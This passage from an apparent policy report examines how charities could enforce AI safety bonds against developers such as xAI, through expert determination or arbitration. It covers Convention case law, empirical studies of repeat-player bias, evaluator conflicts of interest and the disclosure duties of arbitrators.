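### Why an expert's decision is not an award

ICCA tells judges to ask whether a decision brought to them under the Convention came from arbitration and whether it is an award. It lists expert determination, along with mediation and conciliation, among the processes that are not arbitration.

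ICCA defines arbitration as a process in which the parties agree to submit their dispute to a third person, who makes a final and binding decision in place of the courts. An expert who makes a final decision that xAI must forfeit $20 million seems to fit that definition, so courts have to look for something more, such as whether the decision-maker was supposed to act like a judge. Some courts use a meaning of "arbitration" drawn from the treaty itself, as ICCA prefers, while others apply a national law. The same decision might therefore count as an award in one country but not in another.

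*Frydman v. Cosmair*, a 1995 ruling by a federal trial court in New York, shows how the distinction works when someone merely sets a price. According to PastPaperHero's *Frydman v. Cosmair, Inc*, a summary for law students, Frydman had agreed in France to sell shares to the cosmetics company L'Oréal at a price that a man named Mayoux would set. The two sides jointly wrote to Mayoux that his figure would become the contract price. Frydman disliked the figure, and a Paris court annulled it.

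He then sued Cosmair, a company associated with L'Oréal, for fraud in a New York state court. Cosmair moved the case to federal court, as American law allows when a case concerns an arbitration agreement or award under the Convention. The federal judge sent it back, finding that the Convention did not apply because Mayoux had supplied a missing contract term rather than judged a dispute about anyone's rights. The judge considered what Mayoux had been asked to do, not what anyone called it. The labels are inconsistent. Quimbee's *Frydman v. Cosmair, Inc*, another student summary, describes Mayoux as having arbitrated both proceedings that involved him.

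An expert who only measures a dishonesty rate is doing something similar to Mayoux in *Frydman*, especially if the bond requires the measurement whether or not anyone disagrees. But an expert who decides whether xAI broke its promise is judging a dispute about rights, and a court that followed *Frydman* might well call that arbitration. *Frydman* was a single trial judge's decision about a share price, however, and other courts need not follow it. Delaware's test, which depends on how much authority the parties gave the expert, could produce a different answer.

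Persuading a court that the expert was really an arbitrator could also hurt the charity. If the expert's decision became an award and she had not heard argument from both sides, xAI could invoke Article V and say that it had no chance to present its case. The award might then be unenforceable even if she had followed her contract perfectly.

### Suing on the contract

Without the Convention, the charity enforces an expert's decision by suing for breach of contract. It has to show that xAI agreed to pay if the expert found a breach, that she found one, and that xAI did not pay. xAI can raise any available challenge to the expert's decision. If the charity wins, it gets an ordinary court judgment. If xAI's assets are in another country, the charity must then ask the courts there to enforce the judgment, and no treaty on court judgments has nearly as many members as the Convention.

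Some courts can shorten this with a summary judgment, which decides a clear case without a full trial. If the contract has an arbitration clause, the charity can arbitrate the failure to pay and obtain an award, as in UNCITRAL's compliance arbitration. Either way, the charity needs a second proceeding, and what the court or tribunal can order depends on the applicable law. It might order xAI to pay the agreed sum, or only to compensate the charity for its loss, which could be close to zero.

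How well this works varies by country. Legal systems fall into roughly four groups:

| Attitude to expert determination | Likely result for the charity |
|---|---|
| Established support, for questions of fact and of law | A court will uphold the decision unless xAI proves a recognised ground of challenge |
| Limited support, for example only for facts or only for filling gaps in a contract | A court may accept a measured score but not a ruling that xAI broke its promise |
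| Little law or experience | Nobody can confidently predict the result |
| Hostility | A court may treat the clause as void because it takes the dispute away from the courts |

England belongs in the first group. But even if English law governs the contract, the country where the charity tries to collect may also apply its own rules. If that country is in the last group, its courts might refuse to enforce the expert's decision even after an English judge has upheld it. Going through arbitration is safer, but a tribunal sitting in a hostile country might still decline to give effect to the decision, or the local courts might interfere with its award.

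Lawyers also disagree about which country's law should govern the expert's procedure and powers. It could be the law that governs the contract, the law of the place where the expert works or, if there is an arbitration clause, the law of the seat. For a $20 million bond, a dispute over that choice could cost more than the expert's fee. The parties can avoid most of that dispute by choosing one supportive country for the governing law, the escrow account and the seat of any arbitration. The charity may then never have to enforce the decision in another country.

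### A treaty for experts?

Under the Singapore Convention, a 2018 UN treaty, the courts of member states give effect to settlements reached through mediation. No similar treaty covers expert determination or dispute boards. An academic proposal to fill this gap would require member states both to honour agreements to use an expert or a dispute board and to enforce the resulting decisions directly, without a separate suit for breach.

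The proposal would cover binding decisions on fact or law, including provisional ones that a tribunal can later reverse. It would exclude advisory opinions. It would also exclude experts who merely complete a contract, as Mayoux did, because enforcing a price set by an expert amounts to enforcing an ordinary contract term, and no treaty treats other contract terms so favourably. An expert who ruled on a forfeiture claim would therefore be covered, but one who measured a model's dishonesty every quarter, with no dispute pending, probably would not.

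The main argument for such a treaty is freedom of contract. If a developer and a charity have agreed to be bound by a researcher's answer, it is hard to see why that agreement should be unenforceable abroad. Supporters also expect savings, because the parties would no longer have to investigate the law of every country where they might need to collect, and companies that now choose arbitration only for enforcement could use a quicker process.

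The most serious objection is that courts might end up enforcing unjust decisions, which critics say could be little better than a coin toss. An expert may have no legal training, may decide without hearing both sides and, in many countries, need not be impartial. The treaty could let courts refuse decisions from experts who were biased or unfair. But experts would then protect themselves with hearings, written submissions and long reasons. This leads to the second objection, that the process would become close to arbitration in both form and price. Attempts to meet that objection would in turn make the first one worse.

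Many countries also have little experience with expert determination, and nobody has shown that the industries that use it want a treaty enough to press governments for one. A model law that countries could adopt one at a time might be easier to achieve and could persuade some sceptical countries to change.

The objection about fairness seems strong for safety bonds. Taking $20 million from a developer because its safeguards were not "adequate" is different from pricing a company's shares from its accounts, and the developer could reasonably expect a hearing before foreign courts enforced the decision. The parties can already get most of what the treaty would offer by appointing the same researcher as sole arbitrator. She would have to hear both sides and decide on evidence they had both seen, and if she did, her decision would be an award.

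## Do arbitrators favour companies that appear before them often?

A researcher who sat as sole arbitrator on an AI bond would earn a fee and might hope to be appointed again. xAI could have bonds on several models and return to arbitration within a year, whereas the charity might never bring a second claim. Lawyers call xAI a repeat player, meaning a party that appears often before the same forum, and the charity a one-shot party. If arbitrators favour repeat players, the charity is at a disadvantage even before the arbitrator examines the model.

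Nearly all the evidence comes from American disputes between individuals and companies, because that is where researchers can get data. California requires arbitration providers to publish basic facts about consumer and employment cases, and the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the largest provider of employment arbitration, publishes them for its cases nationwide. These disclosures list the company, arbitrator, dates, claims, awards and fees. They omit the legal basis of the claim and the arbitrator's reasons, so researchers can seldom tell whether the winning side deserved to win.

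### How wide the gap is

Amsler (1997), then writing as Lisa Bingham, examined 270 AAA awards from 1993 and 1994 in *Employment Arbitration*. She counted an employer as a repeat player if it appeared more than once in the sample. Employees who won against repeat players recovered 11% of what they had claimed, compared with 48% for those who won against employers that appeared once. Her earlier paper, *Is There a Bias in Arbitration of Nonunion Employment Disputes* (Bingham 1995), had found that employees recovered a larger share of their claims than employers did of theirs, which one would not expect if arbitrators favoured the richer party. But that comparison could not have revealed a bias towards frequent employers in particular.

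*An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) used the California filings to build a much larger sample. The sample covers every AAA employment case under an employer-written arbitration procedure that was filed and closed between 2003 and 2007, of which 1,213 ended in an award. Employees received an average of $40,546 against one-shot employers and $16,134 against repeat players, with losses counted as zero.

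Two studies examined the same question for consumers. Drahozal and Zyontz's *An Empirical Study of AAA Consumer Arbitrations* (2010) covers 240 consumer claims that arbitrators decided in the last nine months of 2007. Horton and Chandrasekher's *After the Revolution* (2015) covers 4,839 cases that consumers filed between July 2009 and December 2013, of which 1,407 reached an award.

| Study | AAA awards compared | Claimants' win rate against one-shot companies | Claimants' win rate against repeat players |
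|---|---|---|---|
| Amsler | 270 employment, 1993–1994 | 71% | 16% |
| Colvin | 1,212 employment, 2003–2007 | 31.6% | 16.9% |
| Drahozal and Zyontz | 240 consumer, 2007 | 55% | 52% |
| Horton and Chandrasekher | 1,329 consumer, 2009–2013 | 42% | 31% |

The gap in the oldest sample is very large, but part of it may have little to do with arbitrators. Colvin notes that early studies tended to mix claims by senior executives under contracts they had negotiated themselves with claims by ordinary employees under procedures the employer imposed on everyone. Executives win more often. An employer with a single case may well have been sued by an executive, while an employer with many cases probably has a standard clause for all its staff. Colvin's sample excludes negotiated contracts, and its gap is much narrower.

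The gap is still large, and a later study found the same thing. *Individual Employment Rights Arbitration in the United States* covers 2,802 AAA awards over eleven years and reports that larger employers with more cases won more often and paid less when they lost. The two samples may overlap, so this is not entirely independent confirmation.

The consumer results are less consistent. Drahozal and Zyontz found a difference of three percentage points, which could easily be chance in a sample of 240, and the average award was slightly higher against repeat players. They also tried a second definition of repeat player, counting companies that had given the AAA standing instructions on where to send claims. Those companies did better, which Drahozal and Zyontz attributed to the companies settling more often.

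### Four possible reasons

Arbitrators may rule for a company that appears before them often because they want it to appoint them again. The company may know which arbitrators tend to favour it and get them appointed. It may have better lawyers, or have learned how the forum works. Or it may settle the strong claims against it early, so that arbitrators mostly see weak ones.

Of the four explanations, only the hope of reappointment requires an arbitrator to change her ruling. But losing because the company picked a sympathetic arbitrator is just as bad for the claimant. Good lawyers and early settlement are less troubling, and settlement may even mean that the company treats people well. Each of the four would produce the gap in the table, so telling them apart requires other data.

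| Explanation | What one would expect to see | Data needed to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Hope of reappointment | The same arbitrator is kinder to companies likely to return than to others with similar cases | Many decisions by each arbitrator, with some measure of the strength of each claim |
| Better choice of arbitrators | Frequent companies get arbitrators who also favour companies in other people's cases | The names of the candidates whom the parties rejected |
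| Experience and lawyers | A company does better in its later cases, or only when it hires certain lawyers | The order of each company's cases and the names of its lawyers |
| Early settlement | The gap shrinks once settlements count as results | The terms of settlements, which are usually confidential |

The California filings contain some of the first and third kinds of data but almost none of the rest. They do not show how strong a claim was.

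### Do arbitrators reward companies that reappoint them?

Colvin looked for signs of reappointment in "repeat pairings", where the same arbitrator heard more than one case involving the same employer. Among repeat employers' cases, employees won 12.0% of the 216 repeat pairings and 18.6% of the rest. They won about 26 of the repeat pairings and would have won about 40 at the higher rate, so the finding depends on roughly 14 cases.

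He then estimated the effects together, controlling for the year and for whether the employee had a lawyer. Facing a repeat employer multiplied the employee's odds of winning by 0.514, and a repeat pairing multiplied them again by 0.598. Colvin describes the first figure as a 48.6% lower chance of winning, but odds and chances are different things. An employee with a 31.6% chance against a one-shot employer has odds of $0.316/0.684 \approx 0.462$. Against a repeat employer, her chance becomes

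$$\frac{0.462 \times 0.514}{1 + 0.462 \times 0.514} \approx 0.19,$$

which is about 39% lower. A repeat pairing would bring it down to about 12%.

Colvin counts an arbitrator's first case for an employer as part of a repeat pairing if the employer later uses that arbitrator again. He includes the first case because an arbitrator who wants more work might try to please the employer from the start. This is plausible, but an employer that has just lost is unlikely to want the same arbitrator again, so a first case is more likely to lead to a repeat pairing if the employer won it. Employers would then appear to do better in repeat pairings even if no arbitrator had ever favoured them. His main measure therefore cannot distinguish arbitrators who try to please an employer from employers who return to arbitrators they like.

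Colvin also tried counting only the second and later cases, as other researchers had proposed. The employee win rates were then 17.9% and 11.4%, nearly the same gap, but with only 123 pairings it was significant only at the looser 10% level. This method removes the problem with the first case, but it does not show whether the arbitrator favoured the employer out of gratitude or had always favoured employers.

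Colvin also suggests that his figures may understate the problem. Some experienced lawyers for employees agree with employers' lawyers to use the same trusted arbitrators repeatedly. Those pairings are balanced, and if they could be removed from the sample, the remaining pairings might show worse results for employees.

Horton and Chandrasekher found a repeat-pairing effect among consumers when they used Colvin's method. Consumers won 23% of repeat pairings and 38% of other cases, and with Colvin's controls, a repeat pairing multiplied their odds of winning by 0.588, almost exactly Colvin's figure. The effect disappeared when, instead of treating all repeat players alike, they grouped companies by number of cases (1, 2 to 11, 12 to 127, 128 to 276, and more than 276).

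Instead, they found a large advantage for a handful of companies. Consumers did about as well against companies with up to 127 cases as against one-shot companies. But their odds of winning were 79% lower against the next group of four companies (AT&T, American Express Centurion, Discover Bank and Sallie Mae) and 94% lower against the top two, AT&T Mobility and Citibank. A consumer with a 42% chance of winning against a one-shot company would have about a 13% chance against the group of four and a 4% chance against the top two. Consumers won just three awards against the top two.

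These six companies appeared in 23% of the awards but 64% of the repeat pairings, because a company with hundreds of cases will keep meeting the same arbitrators. If a study does not separate them from other repeat players, their general success can look like an effect of familiarity. Horton and Chandrasekher think this happened to Bingham and Colvin. They also point out that a company had little power to reward any one arbitrator, because the AAA chose the arbitrator unless the parties agreed otherwise, and 1,279 arbitrators appear in the data.

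This is good evidence against the idea that arbitrators favour companies they have already met, but weaker evidence against bias in general. An arbitrator who hoped for work from Citibank would have the same reason to please it in their first case together as in their fifth, so comparing pairings would not reveal the bias. Horton and Chandrasekher's roster argument addresses this point better, though both sides could object to the AAA's choice, and companies might object to an arbitrator with a reputation for generous awards.

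In employment arbitration, the eleven-year study of 2,802 awards again found that employers who used the same arbitrator several times won more often and paid less. It also found that experienced labour arbitrators ruled for employees less often than other arbitrators did. Labour arbitrators make their living from disputes between unions and employers, where both sides are repeat players and either can refuse to appoint them again. If the hope of work from employers were the main influence on awards, one might expect arbitrators who also rely on unions for work to be more generous to employees.

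### Do companies choose better arbitrators?

A company can gain from experience in choosing arbitrators even if every arbitrator is honest. Suppose the institution sends both sides the same three names. One arbitrator tends to favour companies, one tends to favour claimants, and one favours neither. Each side strikes one name, and the institution picks at random from whoever is left. If both sides know the arbitrators' records, each strikes the one who tends to favour the other side, and the neutral arbitrator gets the case.

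Now suppose that only the company knows the records. It strikes the arbitrator who favours claimants, and the claimant strikes a name at random. If she happens to strike the neutral arbitrator, only the one who favours companies is left. If she strikes the same name as the company, two remain and it is a coin toss. The chance that the case goes to the arbitrator who favours companies is

$$\frac{1}{3}\times 1 + \frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3}\times 0 = \frac{1}{2},$$

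and the chance that it goes to the one who favours claimants is zero. The rules treated both sides identically.

To test whether arbitrators favour companies that appear before them often, a researcher needs to know which arbitrators the parties turned down, and the securities industry keeps such records. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied two decades of investors' claims. For each case, they had the randomly generated list of candidates that both sides received, the arbitrator who was appointed and the outcome. They conclude that firms know more than consumers about the candidates, and that this leads to awards that favour the industry.

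Arbitration is mandatory for these disputes, which also helps researchers because the parties cannot choose between arbitration and court. Egan and colleagues point this out in a 2019 draft covering roughly 9,000 cases. They also found that some arbitrators were systematically friendlier to the industry than others. A firm can gain from knowing the candidates only if they differ in this way.

The size of the effect is harder to establish. In the 2018 version of the paper, Egan and colleagues estimated that awards would rise by $60,000 on average if neither side had any say in choosing the arbitrator. This figure comes from a model of how the parties choose, fitted to the cases, so it depends on the model's accuracy. Under the same model, giving the parties more choice would help consumers who knew the arbitrators' records and hurt those who did not, as one would expect if the problem is unequal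 information.

Some securities arbitrators also work as lawyers in other arbitrations. Choi, Fisch and Pritchard (2010) found in *Attorneys as Arbitrators* that those who represented brokerage firms or brokers awarded investors significantly less than other arbitrators did, while those who represented investors, or both sides, showed no significant difference. The brokers' lawyers may have been protecting their clients' interests, or they may just have come to see disputes as brokers do. A firm that knew which arbitrators represented which side could use that knowledge when choosing among them.

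Colvin's data hint at the same thing. Employees without a lawyer won 21.2% of cases that were not repeat pairings and only 8.0% of those that were. For employees with a lawyer, the figures were 24.4% and 14.7%. Employees without a lawyer are the least likely to know an arbitrator's history, so they would suffer most if their employer knew it well. But lawyers turn down weak cases, so unrepresented employees may have had weaker ones, and the number of them in repeat pairings must have been small.

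The securities research compares firms with consumers, so it does not show that a brokerage with a thousand cases chooses arbitrators better than one with ten. A small firm could presumably get the same knowledge by hiring a lawyer who specialises in these cases. The research therefore supports skill in choosing arbitrators as one reason companies might win, but it does not prove that this is why the most frequent companies do better than the rest.

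### Is it experience, or good lawyers?

In their 2015 article, Horton and Chandrasekher thought skill was the most plausible explanation for the six companies' success. These companies have seen more awards than any consumer has, which helps them because most arbitration decisions are confidential. They can also afford to spend more on a case than it is worth, because the same argument may come up in hundreds of others.

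Horton and Chandrasekher had some evidence that practice helped these companies. Consumers won 14% of awards against them in 2010, 17% in 2011, 9% in 2012 and 3% in 2013, though the series is short and the rate rose before it fell. Money alone did not seem to explain the companies' success, since Verizon, T-Mobile and Wells Fargo could all afford excellent lawyers but, with fewer cases, did no better than one-shot companies. The researchers could not check who the companies' lawyers were, because the AAA does not identify them.

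The same two researchers later tested this explanation using 4,570 AAA consumer awards and came to a different view, according to the abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Chanrasekhar & Horton paper examines the source of the repeat player effect*. If the advantage comes from experience, a company should do better as its cases accumulate, whereas an advantage that comes from something about the company itself should be there more or less from the beginning. The awards fitted the second pattern better.

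That result makes learning from experience less likely to be the main cause, but it leaves several explanations to do with the company itself. The company may have a better legal department, attract a different kind of dispute, or tend to settle with customers who have a good complaint. Arbitrators may even favour it in the hope of future appointments, if they can tell from the start which companies will be back.

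Claimants' lawyers can be repeat players too, which might offset the companies' advantage. In *Arbitration Nation* (2019), Chandrasekher and Horton used data from four arbitration providers and found that repeat businesses did better, but so did plaintiffs' law firms with arbitration experience. Their 2015 data had seemed to show the reverse for lawyers, with consumers who hired the lawyers who appeared most often having far lower odds of winning than consumers with no lawyer.

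The reason was a single law firm, which had brought all 76 of the cases in that category on behalf of people in debt. It had apparently filed the same standard complaint against one lender after another, and critics alleged that it did so to harass them. The regression result therefore reflected one firm's habits rather than the effect of experience. The finding about very frequent companies relies on six companies, too few to rule out a similar problem. *Beyond Repeat Players* (Lamare, 2016) similarly argues for a more nuanced account of experience, and examines employers, arbitrators and attorneys separately in securities-industry employment disputes.

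### Do companies settle the claims they would lose?

Most claims never reach an award. In Colvin's sample, 59% settled and only 31% went to a decision, so a company's record before arbitrators depends heavily on which claims it settles. Imagine two companies that each face 100 claims, 40 of them good, before arbitrators who uphold every good claim and no others. The first company settles nothing and loses 40% of its cases. The second settles 30 of the good claims, arbitrates the other 70 and loses 10 of them, or 14%. Differences in settlement can therefore produce a gap as wide as most of those in the studies, even when the arbitrators are unbiased.

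Elizabeth Hill proposed an explanation of this kind in 2003, after reviewing 200 AAA employment cases. According to Horton and Chandrasekher, she argued that large employers often resolve the good claims through internal complaint procedures, so arbitrators mostly hear hopeless appeals. She found only two instances of an employer meeting the same arbitrator twice, and rejected the idea of a cosy network between them. Two instances are too few to show whether such a network exists. She also did not measure the difference in win rates between repeat and one-shot employers that she was trying to explain.

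Horton and Chandrasekher tested the settlement explanation as well as their data allowed. If the most frequent companies settled more good claims, more of their cases might end before an award. The companies with 128 to 276 cases did not differ from one-shot companies in this respect. The two biggest did, but only because of 1,094 claims that consumers filed against AT&T Mobility in October 2012. Without those claims, the difference disappeared.

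The test is crude, as the paper acknowledges. The AAA recorded some settlements as withdrawals, so a recorded withdrawal could mean that the consumer had been paid or had given up. Which claims settle matters as well as how many, because a company could settle the same share of its cases as other companies but choose better which ones to settle.

The results are also harder to interpret because three of the six companies, AT&T, AT&T Mobility and Sallie Mae, promised $7,500 to consumers whose award exceeded the company's last offer. This gave the companies a reason to offer more, and consumers a reason to reject the offer and seek a higher award. Horton and Chandrasekher doubt that the bonus changed much, since the average claim against the six companies was about $34,000.

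The kind of dispute may matter as much as settlement. Horton and Chandrasekher cite figures from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, on AAA cases filed in 2010 and 2011. Consumers challenging a debt won 7 of 66 awards (11%), while those with other complaints won 25 of 92 (27%). Four of the six very frequent companies were lenders, which naturally have many cases about debts. The regressions controlled for the amount of the claim and how the arbitrator heard it, but not for whether it concerned a debt.

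Selection can also work against repeat players. *Whither repeat players* (2023) covers 9.8 million disputes in Russia's commercial courts from 2012 to 2019 and reports that parties who appeared often generally did worse. Its explanation is that companies with unfair business practices are sued repeatedly and so become repeat players. The courts and disputes are very different from those in the American studies, but there too, how often a company appears depends partly on how it behaves. If frequent American defendants behave worse than others, their win rates may understate any advantage they get from appearing often.

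### Can a whole institution lean?

Comparisons between frequent and infrequent companies cannot detect a bias that favours all companies equally. If every arbitrator on an institution's list favoured companies to the same degree, one-shot companies would benefit as much as repeat players, and the comparison would show no gap. Drahozal and Zyontz's near-equal win rates are therefore consistent with either a completely fair institution or a uniformly biased one.

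An arbitration institution has its own reasons to please companies. The company usually writes the contract and names the institution in it. An institution that annoys a company therefore risks losing the work from every contract that company signs, whereas an arbitrator risks losing only an occasional case. The company often pays the fees too. In Colvin's sample, the employer paid all the arbitration fees beyond a small filing fee in 97% of cases. The AAA requires this to protect employees from the cost, and the rule probably does them more good than harm, but it also means almost all the money comes from the employer.

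Egan and colleagues found something close to an institutional lean in securities arbitration. They attributed 40% of their $60,000 estimate, or about $24,000 a case, to the pool of arbitrators as a whole. Arbitrators are paid only if the parties choose them. Since firms know the arbitrators' records and most consumers don't, arbitrators lose less work by being known to side with the industry than by being known to side with investors. Competition for appointments therefore pulls the entire pool towards the firms. According to the model, even a consumer who knows every arbitrator's record can't avoid this, because the list contains too few arbitrators who would suit her. The hope of appointment could therefore still be a cause, in a form that the studies of repeat pairings could not have detected.

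Comparing arbitration with the courts is one way to look for bias across the whole system. In Colvin's study, employees won 21.4% of their arbitrations, compared with 36.4% of federal job-discrimination trials and 57% of a group of state court trials in earlier studies. Their median award was $36,500, about a fifth of the federal figure after adjusting for inflation. But Colvin warns that the cases may not be alike. Arbitration may attract smaller claims, and somewhat more cases settle before trial than before an award. Companies that litigate often may also have advantages in court, where the parties don't choose the judge, so better results for companies that arbitrate often don't by themselves show that arbitrators favour them.

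The National Arbitration Forum, an American provider, handled many disputes for financial companies. Horton and Chandrasekher describe a study by the accounting firm E&Y of claims that consumers brought there between 2000 and 2004. Consumers won something in 53 of 97 awards, or 55%, which E&Y took as evidence that arbitration was not harming them. This win rate proves little, because it leaves out cases that companies brought against consumers, for example to collect debts, and counts an award of $1 as a win.

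A deeper objection to E&Y's inference is that a forum's win rate doesn't measure its fairness. According to a theory by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, two sides who can both predict the outcome of a case will settle it to save the expense of fighting. Only the close cases remain, and each side wins about half of those. Suppose that a forum required twice as much proof from consumers as a court would. Once everyone had learned this, consumers would drop or settle the claims that fell short, and the remaining cases would again be close. The win rate would return to about 50%, even though the forum was harsher than a court. The theory assumes that both sides have the same information and the same amount at stake, which is seldom true of a bank and its customer. If those assumptions fail, the win rate could be almost anything, whether or not the forum is fair.

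Comparing institutions would be more informative, but the data have been poor. A 2004 review of six providers, including the AAA and JAMS, reported that consumers and employees won 71% of cases. But as Horton and Chandrasekher point out, 86% of the awards in the review did not identify a winner, and the review did not separate people who brought claims from those defending against them.

Colvin suspects that the AAA, which has supplied most of the data, may be a best case. It has signed up to standards of fair procedure for consumers and employees and checks that companies follow them. A company that dislikes those standards can name a different institution in its contracts, or none, and Colvin fears that institutions will lower their standards to compete for business. One would therefore expect the most bias in the forums that researchers have studied least.

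Claimants tend to do worse against companies that arbitrate often. The association is strongest in AAA employment cases, while in consumer cases six companies account for most of it. Researchers still dispute the cause. The best-supported explanation, which comes from securities research, is that companies know more about the arbitrators when they choose them. Nobody has shown that arbitrators decide cases to please companies that might hire them again, but most of the studies could not have ruled it out.

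## Would the bias carry over to AI developers, and which appointment rules reduce it?

The companies that stood out in the win-rate studies each had hundreds of arbitrations, mostly against people who had only one. No AI developer is likely to have hundreds of bond disputes, so those results carry over only weakly. But AI specialists often have ties to developers of a kind that employment arbitrators seldom have to employers, and these ties are probably a greater risk than repeated appearances in arbitration.

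### Where the comparison breaks down

If five developers each faced one claim every two years, and a panel of three heard each claim, there would be seven or eight appointments a year across the industry. Nobody could make a living from that, so an arbitrator would have little reason to please a developer such as xAI in the hope of another bond case.

The beneficiary could also be a repeat player. A foundation that acted for the public under twenty bonds might appear in arbitration more often than any single developer. With $20 million at stake, both sides could also hire lawyers who know the arbitrators, which would remove much of the advantage companies seem to have had over consumers.

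All of this assumes the beneficiary has money. A small charity with one bond and a volunteer lawyer would be in much the same position as the consumers in the studies. The developer may also have employed a specialist or worked with her on an evaluation, and so know things about her that no law firm can look up.

### Specialists who need the developers

People who can check a safety benchmark are scarcer than lawyers who can interpret a promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the organisations specialising in outside safety assessments of leading models had only a few hundred full-time staff for that work. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had roughly 21 to 50 people, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Many experts also own shares in AI companies, and former employees of private companies may find it hard to sell theirs at short notice.

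Access to models is a less obvious tie between evaluators and developers. Evaluators often need access the public doesn't get, such as to a version of the model without its safeguards, and the developer decides who gets it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that outside evaluators given deep access to a developer's staff and systems may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for future work or grow close to its staff.

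Audit work for an AI developer could be worth much more than an arbitrator's fee. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit of a leading developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one $1 million or more. A researcher whose employer sells audits would have more to fear from losing xAI as a customer than from never sitting as an arbitrator again.

These works describe incentives but don't show that such ties change verdicts. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that researchers still need to study how conflicts of interest affect AI evaluators' judgments. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for evaluators, which would benefit from a larger auditing industry. But they are more believable on this point because they are admitting a weakness in their own position.

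A specialist can also be biased against the developer. She may have gone into safety research because she thinks companies like xAI are reckless. *Key Institutional Considerations* observes that disclosure and recusal (stepping aside from a case) can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. Evaluators get some of their funding from philanthropy, so the specialist's employer and the charity bringing the claim might share a donor. Rules on conflicts should therefore cover ties to both sides.

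### Does it matter who appoints the arbitrator?

On the usual three-person tribunal, each side appoints one arbitrator. A developer can gain from this by choosing someone already inclined to favour it, which researchers call a selection effect. The arbitrator may also favour the developer because it appointed her, which they call an affiliation effect. The two effects are hard to separate using past awards, because parties don't choose their arbitrators at random.

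Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, isolated the affiliation effect with experiments on professional arbitrators. Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* describes one experiment with 266 participants. Each read a short account of an invented dispute and said how the parties should divide the arbitration costs. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to appointment by one of the parties and the rest to blind appointment, in which an arbitrator does not know who chose her. Those appointed by a party were about 20 percentage points more likely to shift costs to the other side.

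Because the assignment was random, the arbitrators' existing sympathies cannot explain the difference. The effect is large for people whose job is to be neutral, and nobody was paying them to favour a side. But arbitrators have wide discretion over costs. They would have less room to favour xAI when deciding whether 71.9% is above a limit of 50%, and more when deciding whether its safeguards were "adequate". The experiment also tested arbitrators individually, whereas on a real tribunal the biases of the two party-appointed arbitrators may cancel each other out, which leaves the decision to the chair.

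One remedy is to let the parties choose the arbitrators without telling the arbitrators who chose them. CPR, an American dispute resolution organisation, has rules for this. Thomas Davis, of the law firm Aceris, thinks they may be a useful compromise, but he knew of no reported case that had used them. He also expected difficulties with interviewing candidates and challenging appointments. Under blinding, parties could still select arbitrators who already favoured their side. xAI, for example, could choose a researcher who had always thought MASK was a poor test, and in such a small field she might well guess who had picked her.

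### What the law says about repeated appointments

The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Halliburton v Chubb* (2020). Halliburton had worked on the oil well that blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010. It paid about $1.1 billion to settle claims, and its insurer, Chubb, refused to cover the settlement. Each side appointed an arbitrator. When the arbitrators could not agree on a chair, the High Court appointed Kenneth Rokison, whom Chubb had proposed. Halliburton had objected, partly because insurers kept appointing the same retired judges and senior barristers.

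Six months later, Chubb appointed Rokison in a second case about the same disaster, brought by the rig's owner, Transocean. He told Transocean about the Halliburton case but did not tell Halliburton about Transocean's. When Halliburton found out, it asked the courts to remove him.

The Supreme Court held that Rokison had breached a legal duty to tell Halliburton. But English courts remove an arbitrator for apparent bias only if a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility that he was biased. The court concluded that such an observer would not have seen one by the time of the removal hearing, because the law on disclosure had been unclear, Rokison's oversight was honest, and he had offered to consider resigning from the later cases if an early ruling did not end them.

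By then he had long since finished the case, and the tribunal had decided for Chubb. Halliburton's own appointee refused to join in the award because of his "profound disquiet about the arbitration's fairness". (Halliburton had itself appointed him in three cases about the disaster without formally disclosing this.)

AI bonds could easily produce the same situation. Suppose two charities hold separate bonds on the same Grok model, and xAI appoints the same researcher in both cases. In the first, xAI learns which arguments about the benchmark persuade her. The second charity took no part in that case and, because arbitration is private, may not know it exists. Lord Hodge, who gave the leading judgment, thought that overlapping appointments alone could create an appearance of bias, depending on the custom in the field.

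A developer could exploit that qualification. The International Bar Association's guidelines say that an arbitrator may have to disclose two or more appointments by the same party within three years. They exempt fields such as shipping and commodities, where arbitrators come from a small pool and everyone knows that parties reuse them. xAI could argue that AI is another such field. The argument should fail while the field has no settled custom, but a bond can rule the argument out by requiring disclosure of every earlier appointment.

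The UK's *Arbitration Act 2025* has since made the duty statutory for arbitrations begun from August 2025. Arbitrators, and people approached about an appointment, must disclose circumstances that "might reasonably give rise to justifiable doubts" about their impartiality, including any they ought to have known about. The parties cannot contract out of this duty. The law firm Reed Smith expects that the courts will still have to clarify how parts of it apply in practice.

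A bond that uses arbitration seated in London gets this protection automatically. The Act does not cover experts who are not arbitrators, so a bond that relies on expert determination should copy the duty into the expert's terms of engagement. American courts can be more tolerant. Lord Hodge cites a 2018 ruling in which a federal appeals court held that an arbitrator's undisclosed relationship with the party that appointed him mattered only if it broke a contractual requirement of disinterestedness or prejudiced the award. A bond seated in New York should therefore require its arbitrators to be disinterested.

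Disclosure costs almost nothing, and it helps the beneficiary most before the appointment, since later challenges rarely succeed. But it does little about attitudes shared by the whole pool of candidates. *Systemic Bias and the Institution of International Arbitration* argues that stricter regulation of individual arbitrators has not dealt with the implicit bias that comes from the culture of arbitration. If every candidate has relied on the same few developers for access, the beneficiary will learn of those ties but have no more independent candidate to appoint.

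### Taking the choice away from the parties

A neutral appointing authority keeps the developer from choosing a sympathetic arbitrator, and keeps the arbitrator from feeling that she owes the developer her appointment. But the parties lose their say in the choice, which may make the loser less willing to accept the result. A neutral authority can also still appoint one side's candidate, as the High Court did in *Halliburton*, where it chose from candidates the parties had put forward. An authority for AI bonds should draw up its own list and should not depend on developers for business.

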